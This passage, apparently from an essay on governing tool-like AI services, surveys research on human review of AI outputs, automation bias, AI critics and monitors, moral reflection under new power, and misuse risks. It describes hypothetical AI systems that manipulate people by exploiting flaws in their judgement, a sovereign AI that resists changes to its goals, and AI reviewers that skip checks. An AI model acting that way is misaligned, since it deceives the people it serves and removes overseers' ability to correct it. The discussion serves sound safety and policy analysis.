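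Something similar has already happened at a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer. Engineers submit such changes for review before adding them to the product. The total number submitted grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

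The company made up most of the difference with AI reviewers, which came to cover about 84% of changes. Human reviewers looked at 68% of changes, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number without any human review rose roughly ninefold by these figures.

The expected harm didn't appear. The company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews may never have caught much. As He and colleagues point out, these measures also miss many defects and any slow decline in the quality of the code. A health ministry also often can't reverse a bad change the way a software company usually can.

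Large volumes also make it harder to judge work by its appearance. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, notes that academic reviewers used to treat a long, polished paper as a sign of months of effort. Now one author can generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. A hurried official who judges a proposal by how thorough it looks has the same problem.

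### Automation bias

The table assumes that reviewers keep looking for flaws, but they may stop because the system is usually right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, leads people to follow wrong advice and miss problems the machine didn't flag.

Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group, and the adjusted difference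 was 14 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations.

Wrong advice misleads experienced people too, though less than inexperienced ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers.

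Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate before they saw the AI's advice, and wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. Time pressure made these errors worse but no more frequent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), respondents from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks.

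The most encouraging evidence comes from a randomised trial in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports finding no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who didn't, so the doctors were evidently not copying its assessments. But if the advice had no visible effect on their diagnoses or treatment plans, the trial provides little evidence about what happens when doctors rely heavily on a system.

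Much of the variation probably depends on how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently. Superhuman advice would be particularly hard to verify, and a long record of success would give people good reason to view the adviser favourably.

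### What a human adds

A reviewer who isn't fooled may still make the decision worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Working together improved results when the human was better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better.

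Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Results varied greatly between studies, and the authors did only small checks on the AI agents. Still, the two analyses agree, although they share almost no studies.

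*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for doctors without one, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, so the doctors with the model had access to better answers than their own but mostly failed to benefit.

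These results suggest that human approval makes decisions worse on average once AI is clearly better than people. But the main purpose of approval is to prevent rare disasters, and the experiments measure only average performance. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 proposals are sound and worth one unit each, and the other would do 500 units of damage. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 30 sound proposals loses 30 units. If she also has a 50% chance of stopping the disaster, she saves 250 units on average. Her review therefore produces an average net gain of 220 units, even though she makes far more mistakes than the AI.

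The case for approval therefore depends on whether people can recognise the disastrous proposal, and research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that they can. Vaccaro and colleagues found that results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although their analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the better results. The ministry might, for example, let the tool forecast the epidemic while its own staff decide which groups to protect first.

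### Laws that require a human

Governments have often assumed that human review works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

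Green first objects that people can't do what these policies require. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve everything. When people use discretion, they often use it badly. London police checking facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight precisely enough to exclude failures like these.

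He also argues that the policies make matters worse by giving false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a human makes the final decision, and then blame that human when something goes wrong. In the ministry, the person blamed would be a junior official who has two minutes for each proposal.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and get public approval. In Drexler's terms, this moves human effort from participation to guidance. People would examine a system once, with time and evidence, instead of rushing through thousands of its outputs. Green wrote mainly about crude risk scores that were often wrong, so part of his case weakens as systems improve. But his demand for evidence becomes more important, because reviewers get less practice at catching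 errors when errors are rare.

### AI critics

The usual reply is that checking a proposal is easier than producing one. No known computer can find the two prime factors of a suitably chosen 600-digit number, but anyone with a laptop can check proposed factors by multiplying them. People who can't design a bridge can still test it by loading it with lorries before it opens. Where checking is hard for people, the independent AI critics that Drexler recommends could direct scarce human attention to where it matters. He thinks this would still work when both the proposers and the critics are superintelligent.

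Early evidence suggests that AI critics find real mistakes. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes pilots at two computer science conferences in which authors received AI feedback on their papers. Of those who wrote theory papers, 35.4% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These authors were experts on their own proofs, so they could tell which criticisms were right.

Critics could also save the ministry's reviewers time. Suppose that, of the 10,000 daily proposals, a critic flags 90% of the 100 flawed ones and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound ones. Reviewers then spend thirty minutes on each of the 585 flagged proposals, which takes about 293 hours, and catch 81 of the 90 flawed ones. Including the ten that the critic missed, 19 flawed proposals get through, compared with 50 when reviewers spent two minutes on every proposal and used more hours.

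If people read only what the critic flags, it has to catch more than about 56% of flawed proposals to do better than the two-minute reading. It may easily do that for ordinary mistakes but miss the most important ones. A critic trained on the same data as the planning tool may make the same error about how the virus spreads. If developers keep adjusting the planning tool until its plans pass, they will also select for flaws the critic can't detect. Drexler's reasons for thinking that AI systems won't collude don't cover these cases, because two systems can make the same mistake without cooperating.

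People may also trust the critic too much or too little. About five in six of the flagged proposals in the example are sound, and reviewers who keep seeing false alarms may start to ignore the critic's warnings. AI reviewers can become careless too. In an experiment from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), some reviewers, apparently language models, were told that drafts were wrong 3% of the time when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers who knew the true rate always checked and let no wrong figures through. Every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the error corrected it, so the failures came from not looking up those lines.

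Explanations from the planning tool help only under certain conditions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit software, summarises earlier research which found that explanations can make people rely on a system too much, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but a minister who couldn't have produced any of the four plans has little basis for deciding in advance.

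Checking an answer therefore has the greatest advantage over producing one when someone can test the answer by calculation or a quick experiment, and the advantage shrinks as the evidence takes longer to arrive. Suppose the planning tool reports that a vaccine is safe for pregnant women, and the critic objects that it will harm some of their children in ways that appear only after several years. No trial can settle this during the epidemic. The minister has to decide which of the two arguments is more convincing when she can't fully follow either. She could let any unresolved objection block a plan, but then an overcautious critic would keep her from acting at all while people died of the virus.

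## Human values and judgement under new power

A minister who fully understood accurate advice would still have to decide what she wanted. Suppose the pandemic is over and the country's legislature is considering whether parents may change their children's genes to make them healthier, cleverer or calmer, and who may settle on Mars and beyond, and under what laws. Its AI services correctly predict the effects of each possible law, and the members understand the predictions. They know how much calmer the next generation would be, but they still have to judge whether a calmer country would be a better one.

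### Why good judgement may not carry over

In 2018, Wei Dai argued that human values probably share two known weaknesses of machine learning. A trained system can fail in unfamiliar conditions, and it can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has found by searching for ones that fool it. For example, a change to a photograph may be too slight for people to notice, yet make the system name the wrong animal. Evolution and upbringing also trained human values on a limited range of situations. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a human to a badly designed AI that has only passed tests on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". Dai had thought of human failures as bugs in rare cases, but the comparison led him to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly all around it.

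Human values can fail, even though they are usually the standard by which people judge an AI. People often regret choices they made with all the facts in front of them. A choice can be mistaken in the sense that the person would reject it after more thought and experience, and Dai's argument relies only on that sense.

Dai's worry that power will outrun moral development is mainly about speed. If gene editing improves slowly, the legislature can allow it for one fatal disease, watch a generation grow up, and then debate the next step. If AI services deliver safe editing for every trait in the same year, legislators must decide at once whether parents may choose an obedient child, with no experience of adults whose parents chose their temperament.

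In a strange enough situation, people's existing values may give nearly random answers. Suppose the Mars charter has to cover minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Under "one person, one vote", a candidate could win by making a million copies of itself the night before the election. But giving each family of copies a single vote seems unfair once the copies have lived apart for twenty years. Members may decide based on which example they heard first, and they would have no way to tell that this had happened.

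An AI that searches for what people want may find options that exploit flaws in their judgement. Suppose that one in ten thousand possible packages of genetic changes exploits some flaw in parents' judgement, so that it appeals to them more than any package that would be good for the child. A clinic offering ten packages has about one chance in a thousand of including one. A service that searches a million will find about a hundred and put them at the top of its list. This requires no intent to deceive, and the service may describe each package accurately. Drexler writes that advanced AI systems will have "enormous scope" to "please the people they harm", and searching for whatever people like best is one way to do so.

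Drexler also recommends training AI systems to predict what people would approve of, and using those predictions to keep other services within acceptable limits. This should help screen out plans that nearly everyone would hate. It helps much less if a service searches for the plan with the highest predicted approval, because accurate predictions of approval also reflect people's weaknesses.

Wrong philosophical arguments could do similar damage. Suppose a member sincerely asks how much weight to give people who don't exist yet. The service replies that future lives count equally, that space could hold trillions of them, and that each year of delay is therefore worse than any present sacrifice. The member concludes that the country should conscript its citizens to build ships. Each step sounds reasonable, and no experiment can show which one is wrong. In writing, AI already persuades people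 better than expert debaters do, and making its answers factually accurate would not prevent ethical mistakes like this one.

Dai also expected several approaches to AI safety to speed up technical progress more than philosophical progress. He compared the difference to the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems in computer science. Problems at the lowest relevant level involve finding out whether some *x* passes a quick test, as when engineers check a rocket design against a weight limit. One level up, *x* has to pass for every possible *y*. At the next level, every *y* must have some *z* that makes the test succeed. A question about the Mars charter can take this last form: is there a charter such that, whatever a future majority tries, the minority has a remedy? Nobody can confirm the answer with one quick check. Many philosophical questions may be harder still, or may not fit the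 hierarchy at all, because people don't agree on the test.

His example is a world that has not yet invented nuclear weapons. Someone builds an obedient AI that is brilliant at developing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that the weapons never existed. But once several countries have the AI, they get the weapons sooner and are hardly any wiser about using them, even though the AI does what its users ask at every stage.

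Dai thought that people would also use AI to corrupt others' values deliberately, and that attack would be easier than defence. Developers can measure whether a message has made its target adopt a value, so they can train a system to produce such messages. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful argument, and nobody has a clear test for that. The legislature could refuse all outside contact, but its members would then lose discussions that might improve their views.

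### Temptation with every request

These problems recur with tools because people have to choose again each time they use one. People also have to work out which short-term requests will lead to a good future. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes this weakness in systems that carry out a series of limited orders, and it counts systems that only answer questions as a subtype. A task-directed system creates "ongoing moral hazard as it is used", whereas with a sovereign the temptation comes chiefly during development, when its makers may not yet have much more power than anyone else.

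In *Moral hazards in AGI development* (2016), Yudkowsky defines moral hazard as the directors of an advanced AI giving in to the temptation to use it in ways the rest of us would consider bad. His example is directors who declare themselves God-Emperors, but most temptations would be smaller. For example, after a legislature approves gene editing for disease, wealthy parents may ask it to allow editing for taller children, and then an army may ask for braver recruits.

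If each request has a probability *p* of leading to a serious abuse, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one abuse in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance of abuse per request, is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one abuse is about 10% after 100 requests and 63% after 1,000. A 5% chance of abuse at the single moment when a sovereign is built would be lower than either figure. But a sovereign built by selfish makers could do permanent damage, whereas one abuse of a tool might affect a single law. The comparison therefore depends on how bad each abuse would be and whether anyone could stop the next one.

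Adding an overseer may only move the temptation to someone else. Yudkowsky suggests requiring both the programmers and the overseers to agree before the AI carries out a task. If each group independently gives in to one request in a thousand, both will give in to the same request only once in a million. The chance of at least one abuse in 1,000 requests then falls from 63% to about 0.1%. But if the second group gives in to half of the requests that the first group gives in to, the chance is still about 39%. Their decisions could be linked in this way if, for example, both groups included parents who want gifted children. Yudkowsky adds that the agreement has to be necessary in practice. If the overseers could have the technology rebuilt in a month to obey only them, the programmers' refusal would do little to stop them.

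### Instinct, reasoning and groups

Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. One reader disagreed, arguing that reflection is the dangerous part and instinct is the safety check. On this view, a person may reason their way to a grand theory that society must kill a whole class of people to reach a golden age, but a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong would stop them.

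Dai replied that instincts also come from narrow experience. He imagined a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut it down? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never plans to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game? Instincts give little guidance on these questions. Always leaving the game running isn't a safe answer either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

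Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses a further reason to doubt inherited values. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines them. A preference for one's own group, for example, could have spread because it helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it was right. The horror of mass killing and the suspicion of strangers may both be old instincts, and people need to reason about which to keep.

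Dai later suggested that instinct and explicit reasoning check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. This seems right for the golden-age theory, because killing is a familiar harm and the instinct against it is strong. The check is weaker when instinct and reasoning make the same mistake. A parent who wants a gifted child may feel drawn to an enhancement and then find reasons for it, without feeling confused.

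The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that Dai's analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looked. He argued that people's quick judgements might be terrible in new environments, but explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions far from those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very close to the ones they learned from. Dai accepted that reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly discussion. But he thought it was often wrong in the short run, and might only ever succeed for a small fraction of people. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which people had exploited such weaknesses without AI. Neither of them had measured how often human judgement fails in unfamiliar situations, so the analogy is a reason for caution but can't be used to estimate the danger.

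Legislatures have many members partly because groups can correct individuals. If 101 members each have a 60% chance of choosing the better law, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. If everyone is guessing, a vote is no better than a coin toss. Adding members therefore helps when people's judgement is already fairly good, and Dai doubts that it will be in new situations.

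Their mistakes may also have a common cause. Shah mentioned that adversarial examples tend to fool image classifiers of different designs, so combining several classifiers mostly doesn't help. Similarly, an argument that exploits a common human weakness could persuade most of a legislature. From 1907, more than thirty American states passed compulsory sterilisation laws, many of them on the advice of respected scientists. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927 by eight votes to one. Other people kept objecting and the states eventually abandoned these laws, but the correction took decades and came too late for the people who had been sterilised.

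### Which choices can be undone

A mistake matters much more if people cannot reverse it after they notice it. The power to repeal a mistaken law is often not enough to undo its effects.

| Choice | Could a later legislature undo it? |
|---|---|
| License an enhancement drug that wears off | Yes, while people are still willing to stop taking it |
| Allow genetic changes that children inherit | It could ban new changes, but would find existing ones very hard to remove after a generation or two |
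| Write a charter for a Mars settlement | Yes, while the settlement depends on supplies from Earth |
| Launch self-copying spacecraft to other stars | Probably not, since a later order might never reach them all |
| Admit a seductive service to every home | In law yes, but voters may no longer want to |
| Hand control to a sovereign | No, if the sovereign resists changes to its aims |

Bad choices are hardest to recognise when they change the people who would have to reverse them. Shah gave the example of a paradise where everyone constantly takes recreational drugs that have no side effects. People there probably wouldn't check whether this was what people had really wanted. Similarly, if a legislature allowed parents to choose obedient children, the next generation of voters might see no reason to object.

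One cautious rule would be never to destroy anything irreplaceable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson holds a similar view. He thinks deleting the last copy of a simulated person is wrong because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. In the game, this rule would require saving the creatures before shutting it down. Dai objected that the rule leaves out how the creatures feel. If one of them is suffering terribly with no end in sight, keeping it running may be cruel even though it preserves something unique. Delay can also cause permanent losses. While the legislature waits to approve gene editing, children will die of diseases that the technology could have prevented.

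### A long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself reasonably secure and then take time to work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. For the Mars charter, this could mean allowing research stations but banning permanent settlement for fifty years.

A simple calculation shows when waiting helps. Suppose a good charter is worth one unit a year for a thousand years and a bad one is worth minus one. Members have a 70% chance of choosing the good one now and a 90% chance after fifty years of reflection, during which they gain nothing.

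| | Choose now | Reflect for fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ever change the charter | 400 | 760 |
| People correct a bad charter after fifty years | 970 | 940 |

Reflection nearly doubles the expected value if the choice is permanent, but people do slightly better by starting at once if they can find and correct a mistake within fifty years. For a permanent choice, reflection only needs to raise the chance of a good decision from 70% to just over 71% to be worth the wait. The lost fifty years hardly matter over such a long period, so the case for waiting depends almost entirely on whether reflection improves judgement at all.

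It might not. If manipulation or a bad philosophical fashion reduced the chance to 60%, waiting would more than halve the expected value, to 190. Some questions need experience as well as argument. Shah mentioned the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding acceptable, agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. People who spend fifty years discussing life on Mars without living there may miss something just as important. Dai answers that people can seek out new experiences once they have found a safe way to do so, instead of being forced into them before they are ready. Small settlements that people could still abandon would fit this idea.

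Dai also proposed a more radical safeguard, an AI whose final goal is whatever a group of idealised people would decide after reflecting in a safe and supportive environment. The AI would learn from actual people at first, but stop relying on them if their values became corrupted. But to do this it would have to resist actual people's attempts to change its final goal, so it would no longer be a tool.

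The long reflection keeps people in charge, but they have to stay at peace and prevent anyone from making an irreversible choice early. They also need AI services that help them reason without steering them. They might manage this, but they would need considerable wisdom and self-control before the reflection had helped them develop more.

### Following human norms

Shah has described a less demanding plan, in which developers teach AI to follow human norms. He argues that AI research will keep improving at teaching systems what to do, and that catastrophe happens when a system doesn't know what *not* to do. Norms could teach it this, because they mostly rule out certain actions and leave many others open. For example, a client doesn't have to tell a cleaner not to smash the vases, because both rely on unwritten rules. People learn such rules fairly well, so Shah thinks they may be easier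 for AI to learn than a complete account of human values.

In this picture, AI systems are tools that improve technology and decisions, and people remain in charge of the overall direction. If people later want an AI that settles space without supervision, they can first reflect on their values and solve the technical problems of building it. Shah says this is quite similar to the success story for comprehensive AI services.

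The plan removes some pressure because nobody has to settle every moral question before using AI. Existing norms would probably stop a service from editing a child's genes without asking the parents. But the legislature has no established norm for what parents may ask for. Shah acknowledges that powerful AI may change technology so quickly that norms have to change quickly too. He thinks AI systems will very likely find harmful actions that fixed rules don't cover. He thinks the plan might work if people keep revising the rules, but considers it too early to say.

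A system could also cause harm by following a good norm with superhuman skill. Many societies let people say almost anything and encourage them to be interesting. This works because no human speaker is interesting enough to take over a listener's life. In discussion of Shah's plan, one reader imagined an AI that follows the same norm and finds a sequence of words that the human brain can't resist. Shah agreed that this was a potential problem and treated it as another case in which technology might require norms to change quickly. That change could be hard to make, because some of the legislators responsible for a new rule about speech might already be under the AI's influence.

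## Who gets access: misuse by many or control by few

Universities, drug companies and foreign governments would also want superhuman AI services like the one that designed the ministry's vaccine, and somebody has to decide who may use them. If millions of people have access, a few will probably try to do harm, but if only a small group has access, that group gains an advantage over everyone else and may use it to take control. Making the tool more obedient solves neither problem, because in both cases it already does what its user asks.

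### How misuse grows with the number of users

The formula for repeated temptation also works for a large number of users. If each of *N* users independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with the tool in one year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

In the table, *p* is one in a million. In the last column, screening stops 99% of attempts, which lowers *p* to one in 100 million.

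| Users | Yearly risk without screening | Yearly risk with screening |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% | 10% |
| 100 million | Practically 100% | 63% |

Stopping 99% of attempts has the same effect as removing 99% of the users. With ten million users, it cuts the yearly risk from near certainty to about 10%, which still adds up to about 63% over a decade. To bring the yearly risk down to 1%, screening would have to stop 99.9% of attempts, or 99.999% with a billion users.

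Nobody knows the value of *p*, the share of users who would attempt a catastrophe in a given year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Vetting users lowers the first number, and making a catastrophe harder to cause lowers the second. Either number may change over time, since one successful attack may inspire others.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might include ideology, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity.

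So far, such people have mostly lacked the means. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have banned physics research and confiscated glass, but students would have worked out what the ban was hiding, and some glass would have escaped confiscation. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and Bostrom regards this as luck.

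Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He attributes the vulnerability to three features of the present world: states can't reliably stop individuals before they act, countries lack a reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

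The more damage a weapon can do, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, one successful group would be enough. An AI tool that gave five semi-skilled people the knowledge of fifty specialists could move a technology towards this second case, even if the tool were not itself a weapon.

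Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cut this kind of risk by only perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. The number could be anywhere from one to 100,000. Halving the residual changes the outcome only if the number required lies between half the present total and the full total. If each power of ten in the range is equally likely, the chance of this is about 6%, because a factor of two covers about 0.3 powers of ten and the range spans five.

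### The unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning user can also cause a disaster. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh them and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country decides for everyone.

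In their model, no actor is selfish or biased, and each one estimates the value of an action and carries it out if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of wrongly approving the action, and this is the value of *p* to use in the formula for misuse. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and about 97% with twenty.

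If five companies have equally powerful AI models and four consider publishing the parameters too dangerous, the fifth can still publish its own, and nobody can recall the copies. Identity checks offer no protection against a company misjudging the danger, since the people who make this mistake are respectable and sincere.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which each member of a group who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. Members can pool their evidence or require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold for that value rises from 0.54 with two actors to 1 with four, so even in a small group, each member should be much more cautious than a single decision-maker.

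*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to this argument, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. This is a serious objection to applying it everywhere, because many useful discoveries began with someone who ignored prevailing opinion. But few of those people could have killed millions by being wrong. The record is a good reason to let people act alone when others can repair the damage, but a much weaker one when they can't. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin imported a couple of dozen rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

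### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

In biology, an attacker also needs manual skill, which a tool that only gives answers can't supply directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI makes up for a lack of laboratory experience. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to complete five tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

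The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The other 76 participants had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, so AI made no clear difference to the main outcome.

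AI did seem to help people make progress. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier on average. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

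So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the three central tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Even a modest boost to each person matters when it applies to a large group. If 100,000 people using only the internet each had a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing a catastrophe, their combined annual risk would be 9.5%. Multiplying each person's chance by 1.32 would raise the combined risk to about 12%, and multiplying it by 2.35 would raise the combined risk to 21%.

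The trial is reassuring about novices who used the models of mid-2025. More capable models have since replaced those models, and might make fewer mistakes such as incorrect DNA sequences. The trial also doesn't measure how much AI helps a trained biologist, who already has the manual skill and may lack only a design. But real attackers would have to find their own laboratory and materials, which the trial gave its participants.

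For tool AI, the most important lesson is that getting advice and acting on it are separate barriers. A terrorist with a tool still has to do the work, and the novices often failed at it even with advice from the best models available. The second barrier is weaker for cyberattacks, because a program that the tool writes on request may itself be the weapon. Defenders can use the same tool to find and repair weaknesses, but they have to do so before an attacker exploits them.

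### Barriers to misuse

The company that runs the tool can check users' identities, which deters those who fear punishment and lets the company ban someone after a dangerous request. Identity checks do little against a person with a clean record who expects to die in an attack. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and notes that vetting is most useful in the first few years of a dangerous technology, when using the technology still takes specialised skill or equipment.

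Tiered access gives different users different capabilities. Suppose ten million people can ask for ordinary help with biology, but only 10,000 verified researchers can ask the tool to redesign a virus. At the same one-in-a-million value of *p*, the researchers pose a risk of about 1% a year. If vetting removes nine in ten dangerous researchers, the risk falls to 0.1%. This calculation assumes that nobody can assemble the same design by asking a series of innocent-looking questions in the public tier. Whoever decides which researchers get access may also shut out independent scientists or those in poorer countries.

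Automated checks on requests cover everyone, but they produce many false alarms. If ten of the ten million users are dangerous, a check that catches 99% of dangerous users will catch about ten people. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless users, it will flag about 10,000 of them. The company can reasonably refuse all of these requests or ask for more information, but the police can't reasonably arrest 10,000 innocent people to stop ten attacks. Bostrom thinks, however, that after the loss of a few cities the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

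A check on DNA orders works at a later stage and doesn't depend on which AI the customer used. Suppliers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Bostrom would rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service than let anyone buy a machine to make it. The main weakness is that an attacker needs only one careless supplier, so one country's rules don't protect the rest of the world. A superhuman design tool might also produce a dangerous sequence that resembles none of the known ones.

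Liability makes companies pay for harm they failed to prevent, which gives them a reason to maintain these checks. It works best when a company can afford to pay for the harm. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of enabling an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. If the firm considers only its own finances, it will spend no more than $50 million a year on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help, although few insurers could pay for damage on this scale either.

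Regulation can require precautions that liability doesn't encourage. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Europe's main AI law gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents. The code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against misuse, but developers can choose whether to sign it. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that companies have too much discretion under these rules, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to enforce them.

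If all these barriers fail, police have to stop the attacker in person. Bostrom describes an extreme system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI software alerts an officer when the recordings show suspicious behavior. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also thinks it would take years to build, while a newly published discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so governments might need it ready in advance.

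Bostrom does not claim that such surveillance would be good overall, and accepts that it could help a despotic government protect itself from rebellion. It might even increase the number of attackers, if harsh policing radicalises people who would otherwise be harmless. Some countries would refuse to install it, so he thinks the worst cases would also require a strong form of global government. Preventing misuse by many people would then mean giving control to a few, and if a harmful ideology captured that government, there might be no rival country left to show people a better way to live.

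### How long access control can last

Most of these barriers depend on a company that runs the tool and can refuse requests. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, removes that control. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it without an identity check and can alter it to stop it refusing dangerous requests. In recent years, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by a few months to about a year. If that continues, restricting a new capability delays its spread but doesn't prevent it.

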